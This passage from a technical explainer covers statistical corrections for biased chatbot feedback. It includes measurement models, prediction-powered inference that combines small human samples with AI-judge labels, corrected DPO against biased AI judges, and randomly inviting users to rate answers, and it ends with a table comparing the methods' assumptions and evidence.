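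Group A's 44% approval, for instance, fits anything from 20% good answers, if $k$ is 0.3, to 95%, if $k$ is 24. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but trying different values of $k$ can still help with a decision. Group B's approval was 80%, and its observed odds were five times group A's, so the chatbot serves group A worse unless group A's complaint ratio is at least five times group B's. A developer who didn't know either ratio could collect a reference sample to check whether the groups' habits differ that much.

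A measurement model can do more when good outside estimates of underreporting exist. Mikhaeil and colleagues predicted diabetes from a national health survey that recorded both diagnoses and blood sugar. Earlier research estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status as an input made its predictions worse. In the measurement model, uninsured people needed more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, with thresholds based on those estimates. This model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests.

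This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people went undiagnosed for their own reasons. But it depends on the 29% and 16% figures being right, and getting those figures required testing people who had no diagnosis. In a separate simulation of crime and arrests, Mikhaeil and colleagues deliberately gave the model wrong values. When they misstated how strongly neighbourhood policing was related to crime, the model's errors again varied systematically with neighbourhood.

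### Combining a few human judgements with many AI labels

Developers who can afford a small reference sample can make it go further with an AI judge. The method, called prediction-powered inference, takes the AI judge's average over all answers and corrects it by the judge's average error on the answers that people have also judged:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all answers}} A_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{judged by people}} (H_i - A_i),$$

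where $A_i$ is the AI judge's label and $H_i$ is the human one. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 100,000 answers. On 500 answers chosen at random it approves 81%, but people approve only 70%. The judge is 11 points too generous, so the estimate is 69%.

If the LLM judge and the human raters disagree on 15% of the 500 answers, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the human judgements alone. It would take about 760 human judgements to get the same precision without the LLM judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected estimate can be more precise than a purely human one when the judge is accurate enough. An inaccurate judge can make the estimate noisier, but a refinement called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving weak predictions less weight.

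*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models using AI judges, with and without correcting for the judges' errors. When the judge was substantially biased, none of the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it 90% of the time, as intended.

The formula is the doubly robust one for the case where every answer has the same chance of receiving a human judgement. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns and Machine Learning* (2025) states that the formula requires human labels to be missing completely at random. If a developer used volunteers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of a random sample, the formula would correct the judge towards the opinions of people who choose to rate answers.

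Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested what happens when that condition fails. They used prices and predictions from satellite images for 46,418 housing records to estimate how price was related to income and other local characteristics. With 1,000 randomly chosen prices, prediction-powered inference was accurate and more precise than using those prices alone. They then made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried was biased, including the ordinary analysis of the recorded prices, and the bias generally grew with the strength of the selection.

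They also tried using the same 1,000 prices to train the predictor and to correct it. For most of the quantities they estimated, the resulting 90% intervals contained the truth only about half the time. The predictor fitted those prices better than it would fit new ones, so its errors on them were misleadingly small. A developer correcting an AI judge should therefore use ratings that weren't used to train it.

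### Correcting the training itself

The same idea can correct a chatbot's training as well as a quality estimate. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) adapt DPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons between answers. They calculate the training loss on a large set labelled by an AI judge. On a smaller set that also has trusted labels, they calculate how much higher or lower the loss is with the judge's labels than with the trusted ones, and subtract that difference from the first figure. They also apply weights, because the answers in the two sets may come from different models.

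They built a known bias into each AI judge and gave 20% of the comparisons trusted labels. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer:

| Task | Bias built into the judge | Both kinds of label simply mixed | Corrected | Trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
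| Dialogue | Favours text the judge itself would write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. The gain in dialogue is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points and comes from a single trained model. A second method, which estimates preferences without the Bradley–Terry formula, was less consistent. On summaries, it did better than the uncorrected version when judged by the model that had supplied the trusted labels, but slightly worse when judged by a different AI model.

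In these comparisons, the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue and from another model for film reviews. No people took part in the labelling. The experiment shows that a few labels from one source can partly correct many from another. If the trusted labels came from users who chose to vote, the method would by design pull the chatbot towards those users' preferences.

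### Inviting users at random

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* argues for targeted interventions in how developers collect preferences, because observational data has limits. One such intervention is to ask users for ratings on randomly chosen chats. The developer then knows each chat's chance of an invitation and doesn't have to estimate it with a model of who volunteers.

The invited users can still ignore the request. If a share $\rho$ of them respond and a share $a$ of the responses are positive, then without any assumption about the silent users the true share of satisfied users can be anywhere in the range

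$$\rho a \;\le\; q \;\le\; \rho a + (1-\rho).$$

With 80% approval among those who respond, the range depends heavily on the response rate:

| Share who respond | Possible share of satisfied users |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% to 99% |
| 37% | 30% to 93% |
| 60% | 48% to 88% |
| 90% | 72% to 82% |

Inviting more people does not narrow these ranges. If a developer randomly invites a million users and only 5% respond, it is left about as uncertain as it was with volunteers, because the complaint ratio now depends on who answers invitations. Song and colleagues' result applies here too, since adding an AI judge would not remove the bias that arises when dissatisfied users are more or less likely than others to respond.

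Karaman's hotel study is the best evidence that invitations can reduce the bias, though all its guests had already answered one survey. Airbnb's coupons suggest a way to look for bias among people who are harder to reach. A chatbot developer could send a reminder or a small reward to a random sample of the invited users. If approval changes as the response rate rises, users who didn't answer at first probably differ from those who did. Even if it doesn't, the people who ignored every request may still be different.

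The developer also has the answers that silent users received, and can ask experts to judge them. Suppose that half of the invited users respond. Experts pass 85% of the answers those users received and 70% of the answers silent users received. Among the users who responded, 90% liked an answer that the experts passed and 30% liked one that they failed, so 81% of them liked their answer. Applying the same two rates to the silent users gives an estimate of 72%. Because the two groups are the same size, the estimate for all invited users is the average, 76.5%.

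This assumes only that silent users and those who give feedback would react the same way to answers that experts rate equally, which is weaker than the original assumption that the two groups are alike. The weaker assumption would fail if people stayed silent because they were annoyed by something experts overlook, such as tone.

### Assumptions and evidence compared

The two 2026 studies of chatbot feedback, one by Wang and colleagues and the other by Morandi and Viswanathan, began with complete labels and simulated who would report, so neither observed who actually stays silent.

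| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity weighting | Within each topic or group, users rate good and bad answers equally often | Ratings and the number of unrated answers, by topic or group | Simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan: off by 0.2 points when the assumption held and 25 points when it did not |
| Doubly robust estimation | Either the weights or the predictions are right | The same, plus a model that predicts quality | Simulation by Wang and colleagues: better than no correction on one dataset of three |
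| Positive-unlabelled learning | Good answers are equally likely to leave a record, or the differences follow a known pattern | Copies or similar signals, plus unlabelled answers | The same simulation: the best such methods beat no correction on all three datasets |
| ImplicitRM | The estimated group probabilities are correct | Copies or similar signals, plus unlabelled answers | The same simulation: highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, with equal reporting of all good answers |
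| Informed priors on clicking | The priors for $r_+$ and $k$ are roughly right | Thumbs counts by topic and outside knowledge of users' habits | Simulation: 50 of 50 intervals contained the truth, all at the same true quality |
| Bayesian measurement model | The outside figures on missing cases are right, or the developer tries a plausible range | Proxy labels and outside estimates | Mikhaeil and colleagues: real diagnoses checked against measured blood sugar |
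| Human sample with AI labels | People judge a random sample that did not train the AI judge | A reference sample and AI labels for all answers | Song and colleagues: housing records with known prices |
| Corrected DPO | The trusted labels represent the target, and the weights account for differences between the answers | A small trusted set and a large AI-labelled set | Xia and colleagues: three tasks, with models supplying the trusted labels |
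| Random invitation | Users who ignore the invitation resemble those who respond | Control over which users to ask | Karaman's hotel guests, whose private ratings were known because they had answered a survey |
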